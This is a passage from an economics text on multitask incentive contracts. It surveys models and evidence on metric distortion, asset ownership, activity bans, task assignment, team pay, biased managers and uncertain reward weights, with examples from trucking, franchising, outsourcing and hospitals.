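A good metric can make the promise less credible by raising V₀. In the model of Baker and colleagues, the metric responds to effort more strongly on some days than on others, and the worker knows which days these are and works hardest on them. The variance of this response, v, measures distortion. If the worker's contribution is worth 1 when it succeeds, the best rate on the metric is (1 − b)/(1 + v), so pay on the metric supplies part of the incentive that the bonus leaves out. The table uses their formulas,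 with a discount rate of 8% and the cost of effort from their figures. Its last column gives the value of the work minus the cost of effort.

| Distortion of the metric, v | Largest credible bonus | Rate on the metric | Share of first-best value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.91 | 91% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.67 | 67% |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.46 | 58% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.15 | 87% |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.07 | 94% |

A firm that improved its metric from v = 3 to v = 0.5 would lose more than a quarter of the value, because its workers would know that with the better metric it could manage well enough without their trust.

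The effect reverses if the formula alone would not be profitable. A firm that broke its promise would then have to close the job, so V₀ is zero whatever the quality of the metric. A better metric raises V and makes a larger bonus credible. Baker and colleagues suggest this as an explanation for Lincoln Electric, a maker of welding equipment whose workers earned about half their pay from piece rates and half from a year-end bonus. Supervisors based the bonus on qualities such as dependability and cooperation. The bonuses were about twice the company's profit after tax, so the company had a strong incentive not to pay them, but it would also have risked losing the gains from the productivity that piece rates encouraged. The case is consistent with the model but does not test it, because Lincoln might have had unusually trustworthy managers.

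Budde found that promising a bonus only for what the metric misses keeps a good metric from undermining judgement. Suppose the school with exact measures can write a contract on test scores but not on portfolio marks. If it relied entirely on a promised bonus, the bonus would have to cover the teacher's whole cost of first-best effort, which is 1. If the school broke the promise, it would lose only 0.1 per period, the difference between the first-best and what test scores alone achieve. The promise is therefore credible only if i is at most 10%.

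Suppose instead that the school keeps paying 0.6 per point of the score. Efforts of (1.2, 0.6) and the first-best (1, 1) both give a score of 3, so only the supervisor's judgement can distinguish them. The first-best efforts cost the teacher 0.1 more, so a bonus of 0.1 is enough, and the school's promise to pay it is credible for any i up to 100%. This assumes that the supervisor sees the teacher's work without error. Budde expects that with noisy judgement the firm would need to accept a less congruent but more precise basis for the bonus.

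A supervisor can also use judgement to decide how much a metric should count. In a second model by Baker and colleagues, the supervisor learns afterwards how easy the metric was to raise and adjusts the reward accordingly. The same problem of trust limits how large an adjustment the firm can promise. Gibbons and Kaplan point out that if only the principal sees the subjective information, getting the principal to reveal it honestly is costly, so the parties may prefer to weight formal measures informally.

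Even an honest supervisor can judge badly. In an experiment by Lipe and Salterio, summarised by Management And Accounting Web, people evaluating divisions with scorecards gave more weight to measures the divisions shared than to those unique to one division. This defeats much of the purpose of choosing measures to suit each division. Supervisors also need a reason to collect good information. Thiele compares hiring a supervisor with buying more measures directly, and finds that a sufficiently precise supervisor is more likely to be worth the expense when the existing measures are badly misaligned.

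### More metrics and less satisfied clients

In theory, a free extra measure cannot make the best contract worse, because the principal can always choose not to tie pay to it. Yet Fitoussi and Gurbaxani, in *IT Outsourcing Contracts and Performance Measurement*, found that clients who used more metrics were less satisfied with the quality of the service. Their 2005 survey covered 55 outsourcing contracts at 42 firms, 14% of the firms they approached. Senior IT executives rated the importance of each objective from 1 to 5, reported which metrics the contract used, and rated how well the vendor had met each objective compared with expectations.

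Two of the results fit the multitask model. For each extra point by which clients rated quality as more important relative to cost, the odds that the contract included a cost-reduction metric were 32% lower, though this estimate is imprecise. Contracts also had about 1.7 more metrics for each point by which quality exceeded the average importance of the client's objectives.

Surprisingly, each extra metric was associated with a quality rating 0.096 points lower (standard error 0.045). Five more metrics would therefore go with a fall of about half a point on the five-point scale. Fitoussi and Gurbaxani argue that a vendor with only one quality metric can take shortcuts to do very well on it. More metrics limit the shortcuts, so performance on each one can fall even as the service as a whole improves.

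Reverse causation is at least as plausible. Clients who expect a difficult project, or who distrust the vendor, have good reason to write more metrics into the contract and are more likely to be disappointed. Clients with more metrics may also notice failures that others miss. The analysis adjusts for how important the client's objectives were, but not for how difficult they were to achieve. Fitoussi and Gurbaxani acknowledge that they cannot establish causation, though they argue that managers usually choose objectives before metrics. But managers could still have foreseen the difficulty when they chose the metrics.

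The number of metrics in a contract is also a poor guide to whether they cover the client's goals, because a dozen metrics can all depend on much the same work. Fitoussi and Gurbaxani report that vendors often say they exceeded the requirements of many service agreements and still left clients dissatisfied. They also cite Xerox's outsourcing contract with the IT company EDS. The contract had detailed metrics for many objectives but none for some important, less tangible ones. Some years later, Xerox felt that EDS had invested too little in the work those unmeasured objectives required.

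## Changing who owns the asset and what else the agent may do

A principal who cannot measure part of a job can still give the agent a reason to do it by letting the agent own the asset that this work builds up. The principal can also forbid activities that compete with the job for the agent's time.

### Who should own the asset

The economist Oliver Williamson observed that firms give employees much weaker incentives than they give independent contractors. A magazine may pay a freelance writer by the word and a staff reporter a fixed salary. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that the difference arises because contractors own the assets they work with, while employees use the firm's.

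In their model, the agent divides effort between producing output (t₁) and looking after an asset (t₂), which might be a machine or the goodwill of customers. Output brings in B(t₁), and care changes the asset's value by V(t₂) on average. There is a noisy measure of output but none of the asset's value. This is realistic, since assets are so hard to value that accountants usually write them down on a fixed schedule. Whoever owns the asset gains or loses from the change in its value. As in the home contractor's case, the two tasks are perfect substitutes and the agent enjoys working up to a total of t̄. The last assumption is that t̄ hours divided well between the tasks produce a larger surplus than any amount of work on one task alone.

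By Proposition 2, an employee should then receive a fixed wage. If contracting is the better arrangement, the contractor should receive a positive rate for output. More noise in either output or asset value, or more risk aversion, favours employment.

An employee paid any positive rate on output will put no effort into the asset, while one on a fixed wage will divide t̄ as the firm asks. A contractor keeps the gains from looking after the asset, so with no pay for output they would spend all their time on care. The firm therefore has to pay for output to get the contractor to do both.

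Without noise, a contractor who receives the full value of output and owns the asset chooses the first-best efforts. An employee on a fixed wage never does, because they stop at t̄, where further work would still be worth its cost. But the contractor bears risk, which costs ½r(α²σₓ² + σᵥ²), where σₓ² is the noise in measured output and σᵥ² the noise in the asset's value. The employee bears none, so as noise grows, the surplus from contracting falls while the surplus from employment stays the same, until employment becomes better.

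Suppose output is worth 4t₁ − t₁², care adds 4t₂ − t₂² to the asset's value, and effort costs ½T² − 2T, where T = t₁ + t₂ is total effort. An employee on a fixed wage puts one unit of effort into each task, and the surplus is 8. If the employee is also paid any positive rate on output, both units go into output and the surplus is at most 6. The table compares employment with contracting when both kinds of noise are equally large and the measure records the value of output.

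| Noise times risk aversion, rσ² | Contractor's best rate on output | Surplus, contractor | Surplus, employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | **9.00** | 8.00 |
| 1 | 0.56 | **8.26** | 8.00 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 7.63 | **8.00** |

When rσ² reaches about 1.4, the best arrangement changes and the rate on output drops from about ½ to zero, although the measure has become only slightly worse. The rate drops all the way to zero because the tasks are perfect substitutes. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that with a more general quadratic cost, an employee might earn some commission, but always less than a contractor.

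Risk aversion is a doubtful explanation when the contractor is a large firm. Holmstrom and Milgrom reply that the same cost would arise in a risk-neutral model in which the principal observes the benefit imperfectly.

### Rules that take the place of pay

An employer can also make the work it wants done more attractive by removing the agent's alternatives. Many offices forbid personal telephone calls, for instance, because a ban is easier to enforce than a limit of 2% of working hours. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of such rules, the employer can ban or allow a private activity but not ration it.

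Let p be the value to the employer of an hour on its task, and α the rate it pays for measured work. If the employee spends tₖ hours on private activity k, they gain vₖ(tₖ), with each extra hour worth less than the one before. All hours are equally tiring. The employee therefore works until

α = C′(total hours)

and gives each permitted activity the hours at which

α = vₖ′(tₖ)

By the first condition, total hours depend only on the rate, so every hour spent on a private activity is one less hour on the employer's task. The employer should allow the activity only if vₖ(tₖ) is greater than ptₖ, meaning that the hours the employee would spend on it are worth more on average than the same hours at work. The employer cares about the employee's private gain because it can pay a lower fixed wage if the job allows the activity.

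Suppose an employee's work is worth $20 an hour. Personal errands are worth $35 an hour to them at first, but this value falls by $30 with each extra hour. Their side business is worth $28 an hour at first, and this value falls by only $2 with each extra hour. The table gives the hours they would choose per week and the resulting gain or loss in total surplus.

| Rate per hour of measured work | Hours on errands | Gain from allowing errands | Hours on side business | Gain from allowing side business |
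|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 1.17 | −$2.92 | 14 | −$84.00 |
| $10 | 0.83 | **$2.08** | 9 | −$9.00 |
| $15 | 0.67 | **$3.33** | 6.5 | **$9.75** |
| $20 | 0.50 | **$3.75** | 4 | **$16.00** |

On a fixed wage, the employer should ban both errands and the side business. It should allow errands once the rate exceeds $5, and the side business once it exceeds $12. The main result of Proposition 3 is that an employee with stronger incentives should have more freedom, because they will use it less.

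The proposition also shows that an employer may be right to ban an activity with a high social value. At a rate of $10, the employer should ban the side business and allow errands. Four hours a week of the side business would add more to the surplus than errands ever could, but the employee would not stop at four hours. If the employer could enforce a four-hour limit, it should allow the side business whatever the rate, so the case for a ban depends on how hard it is to limit the activity.

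Proposition 4 gives the best rate for a given set of permitted activities:

**α = p / (1 + rσ²/R)**

where σ² is the noise in measured work and R is the number of hours that move into the employer's task when the rate rises by $1. A noisier measure lowers the rate, and the lower rate in turn justifies more bans. Allowing more activities raises R, since the employee then has more to give up when the rate goes up, and this justifies a higher rate. Pay and freedom therefore tend to rise together. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's view, the rigid rules of a bureaucracy may be a sensible response to work that is hard to measure. They also expect people who work from home to have more of their pay tied to performance.

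### Employed and independent sales forces

Electronic component manufacturers sell through their own employees in some districts and through independent representatives in others. In 1984 Erin Anderson and David Schmittlein asked managers at these firms how far they agreed that it was "very difficult to measure equitably the results of individual salespeople". According to Holmstrom and Milgrom, this difficulty was the best predictor of an employed sales force. Anderson's *The Salesperson as Outside Agent or Employee* (1985) reached the same main finding with data from 13 manufacturers and 159 US sales districts. Employed sales forces were also more common in districts that needed a lot of non-selling work. Company size and the amount of travel made no difference.

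Both of Holmstrom and Milgrom's models can explain the main finding. In one, an independent representative who owns the customers' goodwill needs strong sales incentives, or they will neglect current sales to cultivate it, and such incentives are costly when sales are badly measured. In the other, the manufacturer may employ its salespeople because it can then stop them from selling other companies' products.

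But a model with only one task also predicts it. Lafontaine and Slade (2013), in *Incentive and Strategic Contracting*, a review of the evidence on franchising and sales forces, suppose that a firm has two noisy signals of the same effort, sales and direct supervision. If the two errors are independent, with variances σ₁² for sales and σ₂² for supervision, the best commission in their model is

1 / (1 + rσ₁² + σ₁²/σ₂²)

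The commission falls as sales become a worse signal, and the firm relies more on supervision, which is easier with employees. The finding about work other than selling is better evidence for a multitask explanation, because a representative on commission has no reason to do work that benefits only the manufacturer.

The main rival theory concerns asset specificity, the extent to which an investment is worth more inside one business relationship than outside it. Someone who has spent a year learning one manufacturer's products is in a weak position if the manufacturer demands better terms, and so is the manufacturer if that person threatens to leave. Williamson's theory predicts that firms will bring such work in-house. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that specific training did not predict the choice of sales force, although confidential information did. Yet in a 1985 study, Anderson found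 more employed sales forces where products were complex and hard to learn, and concluded that the evidence generally supported a transaction cost model, the family of theories that includes Williamson's. That model also includes difficulty in judging performance, so these data cannot distinguish between the theories.

Another weakness is that the measure of difficulty came from managers' opinions. A firm that pays salaries has less need to record each person's sales, so its managers may report that individual results are hard to measure.

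### Franchised restaurants and petrol stations

Fast-food chains offer a sharper contrast in pay between similar workplaces. When Holmstrom and Milgrom wrote, McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30% of their restaurants and franchised the rest. Franchisees kept at least 90% of sales after royalties, while the managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive on sales or profit. Proposition 2 predicts such a jump in incentives, because franchisees who own the business have a stake in its future value, so strong incentives for current sales need not lead them to run it down.

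Lafontaine and Slade report that chains also tend to use a single franchise contract for everyone who joins at the same time. Chains tend to adapt to local conditions by choosing which outlets to franchise. This fits the idea that they are choosing between two very different arrangements, franchising an outlet or running it themselves, but it could also be because writing many contracts is expensive.

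The evidence on risk is less favourable, as it was in Prendergast's review. Proposition 2 predicts more company ownership where returns are noisier, but in five of the seven studies Lafontaine and Slade reviewed, greater risk went with more franchising or more use of outside sales representatives. They suggest that causation may run the other way, because franchisees have more reason to respond to local conditions and so their sales vary more.

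Large outlets are usually company-owned, which fits the theory better, because a franchisee would have more capital at risk. But Lafontaine and Slade admit that they chose their model of outlet size to match this finding, and that one could argue the opposite just as convincingly.

Slade (1996), in *Multitask Agency and Contract Choice*, tested more closely how one task affects pay for another, using contracts between oil companies and their petrol stations in Vancouver. Operators sold petrol and also ran a second business, such as a repair shop or a convenience store. In the model, the operator keeps all the profit from the second business, and the oil company chooses how strongly to reward petrol sales. Slade predicted weaker petrol incentives where the two businesses were more complementary in demand or in the effort they required, or where their fortunes moved together more closely.

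The earlier result that complementary tasks justify a higher rate applied when the second task earned nothing, and the higher rate was a way of encouraging it. An operator who keeps the profits of a shop already has the strongest possible reward for the second task, and so has a reason to attract motorists without being paid much for petrol. If petrol and shop sales rise and fall together, a high petrol commission also adds to a risk the operator already bears.

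Slade found that petrol incentives were stronger at stations that repaired cars than at those with convenience stores. The multitask model predicts this because convenience stores are more complementary to selling petrol. But repair work also depends heavily on the operator's effort, and a one-task model predicts stronger incentives wherever that effort matters more. Shepard (1993), in *Contractual Form, Retail Price, and Asset Characteristics in Gasoline Retailing*, found that oil companies in eastern Massachusetts chose contracts with strong incentives and less direct control where unobservable effort was important. Lafontaine and Slade use repair bays as a sign of such effort in both studies. Slade's result therefore supports the multitask model without ruling out the one-task model.

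### Trucks before and after on-board computers

The strongest evidence comes from a change in what firms could measure. Trucks last longer when driven at a moderate, steady speed, but drivers may prefer to go fast and take longer breaks. Until the late 1980s, a trucking company knew little more than whether the truck had arrived on time. On-board computers then began to record speed, acceleration and fuel use. In *Contractibility and Asset Ownership*, Baker and Hubbard studied what happened to truck ownership, using US census surveys of about 19,000 trucks in 1987 and 35,000 in 1992.

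In their theory, drivers who own their trucks take better care of them because they pay for the wear they cause. But these drivers can also refuse a return load, which makes it harder for the company to plan and gives them a reason to search for other offers to strengthen their bargaining position. If a computer lets the company check how an employee drives, driver ownership loses its main advantage, while the planning and bargaining problems remain.

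In Proposition 2, better measurement of output favours hiring a contractor, because the firm can then pay for output at less risk. But if the firm can better measure how the agent treats the asset, this favours hiring an employee, because the agent no longer needs to own the asset to have a reason to take care of it.

The share of trucks driven by their owners fell from 14.6% in 1987 to 10.1% in 1992. To see whether computers had contributed, Baker and Hubbard grouped the trucks by state, cargo, trailer type and distance, and compared changes within each group. This removes the effect of lasting differences between groups, such as long-distance food haulage in California and logging in Oregon. Driver ownership fell most where companies adopted the most computers. An increase in adoption from zero to 20% was associated with an 8% fall in the share of owner-drivers, and a 15% fall on long hauls,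 where drivers have the most opportunity to speed and then rest.

Some other change might have encouraged companies both to install computers and to own their trucks. Baker and Hubbard therefore also made an estimate using only the differences in adoption that came from the type of cargo. Companies carrying petroleum or chemicals, for example, had reasons to install computers that were unrelated to who owned the truck, such as satisfying insurers. This method gave a larger effect. By these estimates, computers account for between a quarter and a half of the decline in driver ownership.

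The result is less firm in some versions of the analysis. The main estimates use only the 426 of 3,676 groups that had both kinds of driver in both years. A simpler model that includes all the groups gives an estimated effect close to zero, perhaps because nearly half of them had no owner-drivers in either year and so could not show a decline. For short hauls, the estimated effect has the wrong sign, which Baker and Hubbard attribute to a bias from grouping different kinds of haul together.

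Fuel use is one check on whether the computers changed how people drove. Among long-haul trucks, those with trip recorders, the simpler kind of computer, went 0.29 miles further per gallon than those without when an employee drove, and 0.13 miles further when the owner did. Better maintenance should help both groups equally, so the extra 0.16 suggests that employees with recorders drove more carefully, though the difference is significant only at the 10% level. However, among medium- and long-haul trucks without computers, employees used no more fuel than owners. If ownership makes drivers more careful, we would expect employees to use more, unless companies were already giving them the hauls on which careless driving was least tempting.

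Pay in trucking also departs from Proposition 2. The proposition predicts a fixed wage when the company owns the truck, but drivers on intercity routes generally earn a rate per mile or a share of the revenue whether or not they own it. The trucking evidence still supports the idea that ownership can substitute for measuring care.

Trailers for logs, grain and livestock are more specialised than ordinary vans, yet drivers were more likely to own the trucks that pulled them. On long hauls in 1987, drivers owned 28.6% of these trucks, against 20.8% of trucks pulling trailers for which return loads are usually available. This is evidence against the simplest version of the asset specificity theory, which predicts that companies will own the most specialised equipment. A simple trade-off between incentives and risk does not explain the pattern either, unless owning a truck is for some reason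 less risky when it pulls logs. Bargaining explains it better, because the driver and the company have little to argue about when a logging truck goes home empty.

A more careful theory of specificity could still hold, because a logging trailer suits one use but many customers. Baker and Hubbard also cite Nickerson and Silverman's evidence that drivers are less likely to own trucks whose engines and gearing suit only certain hauls. Baker and Hubbard's explanation draws on the property rights theory of Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore, in which ownership matters because it gives control over whatever the contract leaves open. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model doesn't include bargaining over what the contract leaves open, and the only disadvantage of making the agent an owner is risk.

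In a companion study, *Make Versus Buy in Trucking*, Baker and Hubbard examined whether businesses shipped goods in their own trucks or hired a carrier. Between 1987 and 1997, computer features that monitored drivers led businesses to use their own trucks more, while features that helped match trucks with loads led them to hire carriers more. Baker and Hubbard concluded that incomplete contracts and the design and measurement of jobs both affect who owns the trucks.

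## Dividing tasks between people and choosing who does them

Ownership and bans change what one agent gains from each use of their time. A principal with two agents can also decide which of them does each task. In the school, one teacher could drill basic skills for a bonus while another led discussions on a salary, so the bonus would not take time away from discussions.

Holmstrom and Milgrom analysed how to divide tasks in a model with two identical agents and many small tasks. Effort is equally tiring on every task, and the agents can share a task. Each task's measure depends only on the total effort the agents put into it and on noise that is independent across tasks.

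### One person for each task

By Proposition 5, the principal should never pay both agents for the same task. The risk premium depends on the rate of pay and the noise in the measure, so it is just as large for an agent who does a tenth of the task as for one who does all of it.

Suppose two clerks each spend two hours a day on invoices and two on complaints. To keep them both working on both tasks, the firm must pay each clerk a rate of α on each measure, where α is the marginal cost of effort after four hours. The two clerks' risk premiums add up to rα²(σ₁² + σ₂²). If the firm instead gives all the invoices to one clerk and all the complaints to the other, each clerk still works four hours, so the same α is enough, and each task still gets four hours. But each clerk now bears the noise in only one measure, so the total risk premium falls by half. Any set of shared tasks can be reassigned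 this way if the tasks are small enough to divide up without changing anyone's hours.

Holmstrom and Milgrom believed this was the first formal derivation in the incentives literature of the principle of unity of responsibility, which underlies the theory of hierarchy.

### Grouping tasks by how well they are measured

Proposition 6 concerns which tasks belong together. If one agent works less than the other, that agent's marginal cost of effort is lower, and so is the rate of pay they need. A task with noise σ² adds ½rα²σ² to the risk premium of whoever does it, so the noisiest tasks should go to the agent with the lower rate. The other agent should take the tasks that are easy to measure. (If tasks differ in size, what counts is the noise relative to the effort a task needs, because a long task need not carry more risk than a short one.)

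For example, suppose there are four tasks, and t units of effort on any one of them are worth 60t − 4t² dollars. An agent's cost of effort is ½T², where T is their total effort, so the rate of pay equals T. The four tasks have rσ² values of 0, 1, 2 and 3. The table gives the best result for each way of pairing the tasks.

| Noise in first agent's tasks | Noise in second agent's tasks | Rates of pay | Total risk premium | Surplus |
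|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 3 | 1 and 2 | $7.50, $7.50 | $169 | $450 |
| 0 and 2 | 1 and 3 | $8.57, $6.67 | $162 | $457 |
| 0 and 1 | 2 and 3 | $10.00, $6.00 | $140 | **$480** |

The last row follows Proposition 6. The agent with well-measured tasks earns a high rate and does 10 units of work, while the other does 6.

The advantage comes entirely from treating the agents differently. If the principal wanted 8 units from each, both would need a rate of $8, and the surplus would be $448 however the tasks were paired. In the best pairing, raising the first agent's rate by a dollar from that point would add about $8 to the risk premium, and lowering the second agent's by a dollar would save about $40. Proposition 7 shows more generally that even if two people are identical, it is best to give them different jobs, with less work and weaker incentives in the job that is harder to measure.

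If the hard tasks have no useful measure, the second job pays a fixed wage. The principal then gets only the work the person in that job would do without incentives, which in this example is none.

### Work that is hard to divide

Holmstrom and Milgrom admit that their model exaggerates how freely a principal can sort tasks. A worker packing a clock controls both speed and care through the same movements, so a firm cannot assign speed to one person and care to another. Hiring an inspector would improve the measurement of care but would not separate it from speed.

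The model also assumes that doing one task never makes another easier. If a teacher learns what puzzles a pupil by drilling them in grammar, a colleague who leads the discussions has to be told or work it out separately. The model leaves out the time and effort needed to pass on such knowledge or to coordinate two people's work. When some tasks are large, grouping them by how easily they can be measured may also leave one person with far too much to do.

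Correlated noise can also change the best grouping. If the same local recession would reduce sales of two products, it is better to have different people sell them. Neither person then bears the recession's effect on both products, and the firm can compare their results to see how much of a drop in sales was bad luck.

Combining tasks may be cheaper even without such links. Balmaceda (2014), in *Optimal Task Assignments*, studied risk-neutral agents paid on an aggregate measure. Specialised jobs let the principal obtain any mix of efforts, whereas a combined job allows only some mixes but makes those cheaper to obtain.

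*A Structural Model of a Multitasking Salesforce* (Kim, Sudhir and Uetake, 2022) suggests that dividing a job between specialists can hurt a firm. It uses data from a microfinance lender whose officers both found borrowers and collected repayments. One group of officers was better at finding borrowers and another was better at collecting. The lender did not actually divide the jobs, but Kim, Sudhir and Uetake simulated the change in a model and estimated that letting each group specialise would hurt the firm. Officers know things about borrowers that the lender does not, and those who were good at finding borrowers used this knowledge to bring in bad loans. In the simulation, the harm from this outweighed the gain in efficiency. One likely reason is that an officer who will never have to collect a loan has less reason to worry about whether the borrower can repay it.

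### Sharing results instead of tasks

Corts (2007), in *Teams versus individual accountability*, made a case for shared responsibility that does not depend on cooperation or on one task helping another. In his example, a firm has two customers and must both sell to and look after each one, but it can measure only total sales to each customer. It can give each of two salespeople one customer, or have one person sell to both customers while the other looks after both. Corts calls the second arrangement a team, because each person's pay then depends on results that both of them affect.

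Suppose selling and care are equally valuable, but a unit of selling raises recorded sales by 3 and a unit of care raises them by 1. Doing t units of either task costs ½t², regardless of how much of the other is done. A salesperson who does both tasks for a customer is like the teacher whose test gave basic skills three times the weight of curiosity, and without noise the firm again gets 80% of the first-best surplus. If one person sells and another provides care, the firm can pay the seller ⅓ and the carer 1 per unit of the same recorded sales. Each then does one unit of work for each customer, the first-best amount.

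The disadvantage is that both people now bear the noise in both measures. The table uses Corts's formulas to compare the arrangements when the two measures are equally noisy.

| Noise times risk aversion, rσ² | Share of first-best surplus, one customer each | Share of first-best surplus, team |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | **100%** |
| 0.5 | 76% | **81%** |
| 1 | **73%** | 70% |
| 2 | **67%** | 58% |

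The team is better until rσ² reaches about 0.77. Corts proved that teams are better whenever the measure is distorted enough, and that individual accountability is better whenever the agents are risk-averse enough.

Corts does not directly contradict Proposition 5, because each task in his teams still belongs to one person. Holmstrom and Milgrom gave every measurable task its own measure, so two people would gain nothing by sharing a measure. But when a measure combines tasks, sharing it lets the principal set a separate rate for each task. By Corts's more general result, risk-neutral agents can reach the first-best on ten tasks with four measures, instead of the usual ten, if at least three people divide the tasks and the measures distinguish between the tasks within each job.

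Corts contradicts the advice to group tasks by how well they are measured. Suppose sales to the first customer contain no noise, while sales to the second are so noisy that paying for them is pointless. Sorting by measurability would give each person one customer. The first customer would then yield 80% of the possible surplus. The second would yield nothing, because nobody in Corts's model works without incentives. A team would get the full surplus from the first customer and do no worse on the second. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, by contrast, a person on a fixed wage might look after the second customer quite well. A principal choosing between the two designs therefore needs to know how much work people would do on a salary, and whether the good measures distinguish between tasks.

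Corts cites a study of American clothing manufacturers by John Dunlop and David Weil. Of the firms with traditional assembly lines, 98% paid individual piece rates and none paid group incentives, while 80% of the firms organised in teams paid group incentives. Job design and pay thus varied together, but firms could have adopted teams for other reasons. Corts's model omits several possible effects of team pay. According to IZA World of Labor's *How should teams be formed and managed?*, team pay encourages people to coordinate, solve problems and monitor each other, but paying all members equally may encourage some to let others do the work.

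### Hiring someone who favours the neglected activity

Some jobs consist of a single decision that can't be divided between people, such as how a chief executive splits a budget between profitable projects and projects with a social benefit. *Misaligned Agents* (Chaigneau and Sahuguet, 2026) and *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Sahuguet, 2026), both working papers, propose choosing the person instead. They argue that a firm may do better with a manager who cares more than the firm does about the activity that is harder to measure. The papers share two authors and the same basic model, so their agreement is not independent support.

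In the model, a manager puts a share *a* of the budget into social impact and the rest into profit. The manager privately knows how much spending on each activity will raise its measure (ε₁ for impact and ε₂ for profit, both averaging 1). With rates of b₁ on measured impact and b₂ on measured profit, the manager chooses

a = α + (b₁ε₁ − b₂ε₂)/c

where α is now the share the manager would choose without incentives, and c is how much they dislike departing from it. A higher b₂ makes the manager respond more to what they know about profitable opportunities, which is useful if measured profit tracks real profit. But it also moves money from impact to profit on average, whatever the opportunities. Raising b₁ to compensate would encourage spending that improves the impact score without doing much good. A manager with a higher α cancels the average shift without weakening the response to information.

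Suppose measured profit has a correlation of 0.9 with real profit, and measured impact has a correlation of 0.3 with real impact. The firm's preferred share for impact is 0.5, and the model's other parameters equal 1. The formulas in Chaigneau and colleagues' paper then give the following results.

| | Manager who shares the firm's preference | Manager with the best bias |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred share for impact | 0.50 | 0.65 |
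| Rate on measured impact | 0.25 | 0.225 |
| Rate on measured profit | 0.35 | 0.375 |
| Average share actually spent on impact | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Surplus | 1.195 | **1.203** |

The biased manager gets a stronger incentive for profit and a weaker one for impact, yet spends more on impact. Strong profit incentives at a firm with a social mission therefore do not prove that the firm is hypocritical, and this is one of the main points of both papers.

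Bias adds little here. An unbiased manager on a fixed wage would produce a surplus of 1. Incentive pay adds 0.195 to that, and the best bias adds less than 0.008 more. If profit had a perfect measure and the impact measure were worthless, the bias would increase the gain from incentive pay by an eighth. Too much bias is harmful. In the table's example, a manager who wanted to spend 80% of the budget on impact would be no better than an unbiased one, and a manager with a stronger bias would be worse.

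Bias helps only if one activity has a better measure than the other. Chaigneau and colleagues express this condition as

ρ₂σ₂ᵛ/σ₂ᵖ > ρ₁σ₁ᵛ/σ₁ᵖ

where ρ is the correlation between measured and real results, σᵛ is how much the real return to spending varies, and σᵖ is how much its effect on the measure varies. If the two sides are equal, the firm should hire someone who shares its preferences, even if both measures are poor. Chaigneau and Sahuguet list other cases in which an unbiased manager is best, including when the manager knows nothing useful that the firm does not, when both measures are worthless, and when both reveal real results exactly. The right bias can also disappear during someone's tenure. If a new reporting standard made impact as easy to measure as profit, the manager with an α of 0.65 would be the wrong person for the job.

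There is little direct evidence for the theory. Chaigneau and colleagues cite one study that found better quality at hospitals run by physicians, and another that found nonprofit hospitals increasingly paid their chief executives for profit and size rather than quality. Both findings are consistent with doctors protecting quality because they care about it, while their pay makes them watch the budget. A better test would be whether, as Chaigneau and colleagues predict, the gap between financial and quality incentives is larger for physicians who run hospitals than for other chief executives.

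### Recognising a useful bias

A firm that wants such a manager has to judge whether a candidate's preference is real or feigned. Chaigneau and colleagues suggest that it look at actions that involve a sacrifice, such as donations, volunteering and earlier career choices. In their model, people lose something by acting out of character, and if the loss is large enough, people with different preferences always behave differently. Firms can then infer each person's preference exactly, even though nearly everyone exaggerates or understates it. In one example, managers whose preferred shares for impact range from 0.30 to 0.70 act as if those shares ranged from about 0.34 to 0.66.

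This requires firms to know how much candidates distort their behaviour, which is hard for a hiring committee to judge. Cheap gestures such as a few donations would not be convincing, because they cost little compared with an executive's salary. Giving up a better-paid career is stronger evidence. Firms could also look at decisions the candidate made on a fixed salary, because in the model a manager with no incentives chooses exactly α, whereas decisions made under a bonus reflect both the person and the bonus.

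Firms cannot rely on the right people to apply. Prendergast (2007), in *The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats*, argues that public officials should be biased, sometimes in favour of the people they deal with and sometimes against them, but that self-selection need not produce the right bias. The 2004 draft explains why a job with a lot of discretion can attract both extremes. A welfare office that wants strict officials may attract some people who enjoy refusing claims and others who want to approve claims the office would reject. People with moderate views care less about the outcome, so they don't apply.

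Higher pay can make this worse by attracting people who care only about the money. A bonus can also attract the wrong people, as Chaigneau and Sahuguet acknowledge in discussing hospitals. In their theory, a hospital should hire doctors who like to spend time on advice and difficult cases, and then pay them for short-term results. But that pay will appeal most to doctors who already prefer the procedures that produce those results, so the hospital would have to screen applicants to find the doctors it wants.

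## Keeping the agent uncertain about what will be rewarded

Choosing people for their bias works only if the principal can tell which way they lean. A principal who cannot tell could instead keep the agent uncertain about what will be rewarded, as an unseen examination does. Students who do not know which questions will come up are safest studying the whole syllabus. Jeremy Bentham recommended such tests for the civil service in 1830. *Gaming and Strategic Ambiguity in Incentive Provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2009) quotes his argument that "impossibilizing the knowledge" of where the test would fall made every part of the subject equally worth learning.

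Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood made a similar proposal for English hospitals in the *British Medical Journal* in 2004. The National Health Service scored hospitals on published lists of precisely defined indicators, and hospitals gamed them. Bevan and Hood wanted to "introduce more randomness in the assessment of performance, at the expense of transparency". If a hospital could not predict which indicators would count, concentrating on a few would be risky.

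Ederer and colleagues cite a study by David Dranove and others that found public report cards led American hospitals and doctors to avoid sick patients. But the study compared report cards with no public score, so it does not show that hiding the weights would have helped.

Hidden weights would not stop every kind of gaming either. *U.S. News*, which ranks American law schools, published its weights, and some schools created make-work jobs for their own graduates to improve their employment figures. A school that could do this cheaply would still do it if the weights were hidden, as long as employment was likely to count. At best, uncertainty about weights can persuade people to spread their effort over everything that might count.

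### Why a choice of known contracts fails

Ederer and colleagues asked when it is worth keeping the agent uncertain about what will be rewarded. In their model, the principal wants balanced effort and cannot split the job between two people. As before, the agent will do both tasks only if the harder one pays λ times as much, and only the agent knows which task is harder.

An example shows why offering a choice of contracts does not solve this. Suppose contract A pays 0.4 per unit of task 1 and 0.6 per unit of task 2, and contract B reverses the rates. The cost of effort is ½T², where T is effort on the agent's easier task plus λ = 1.5 times effort on the harder one.

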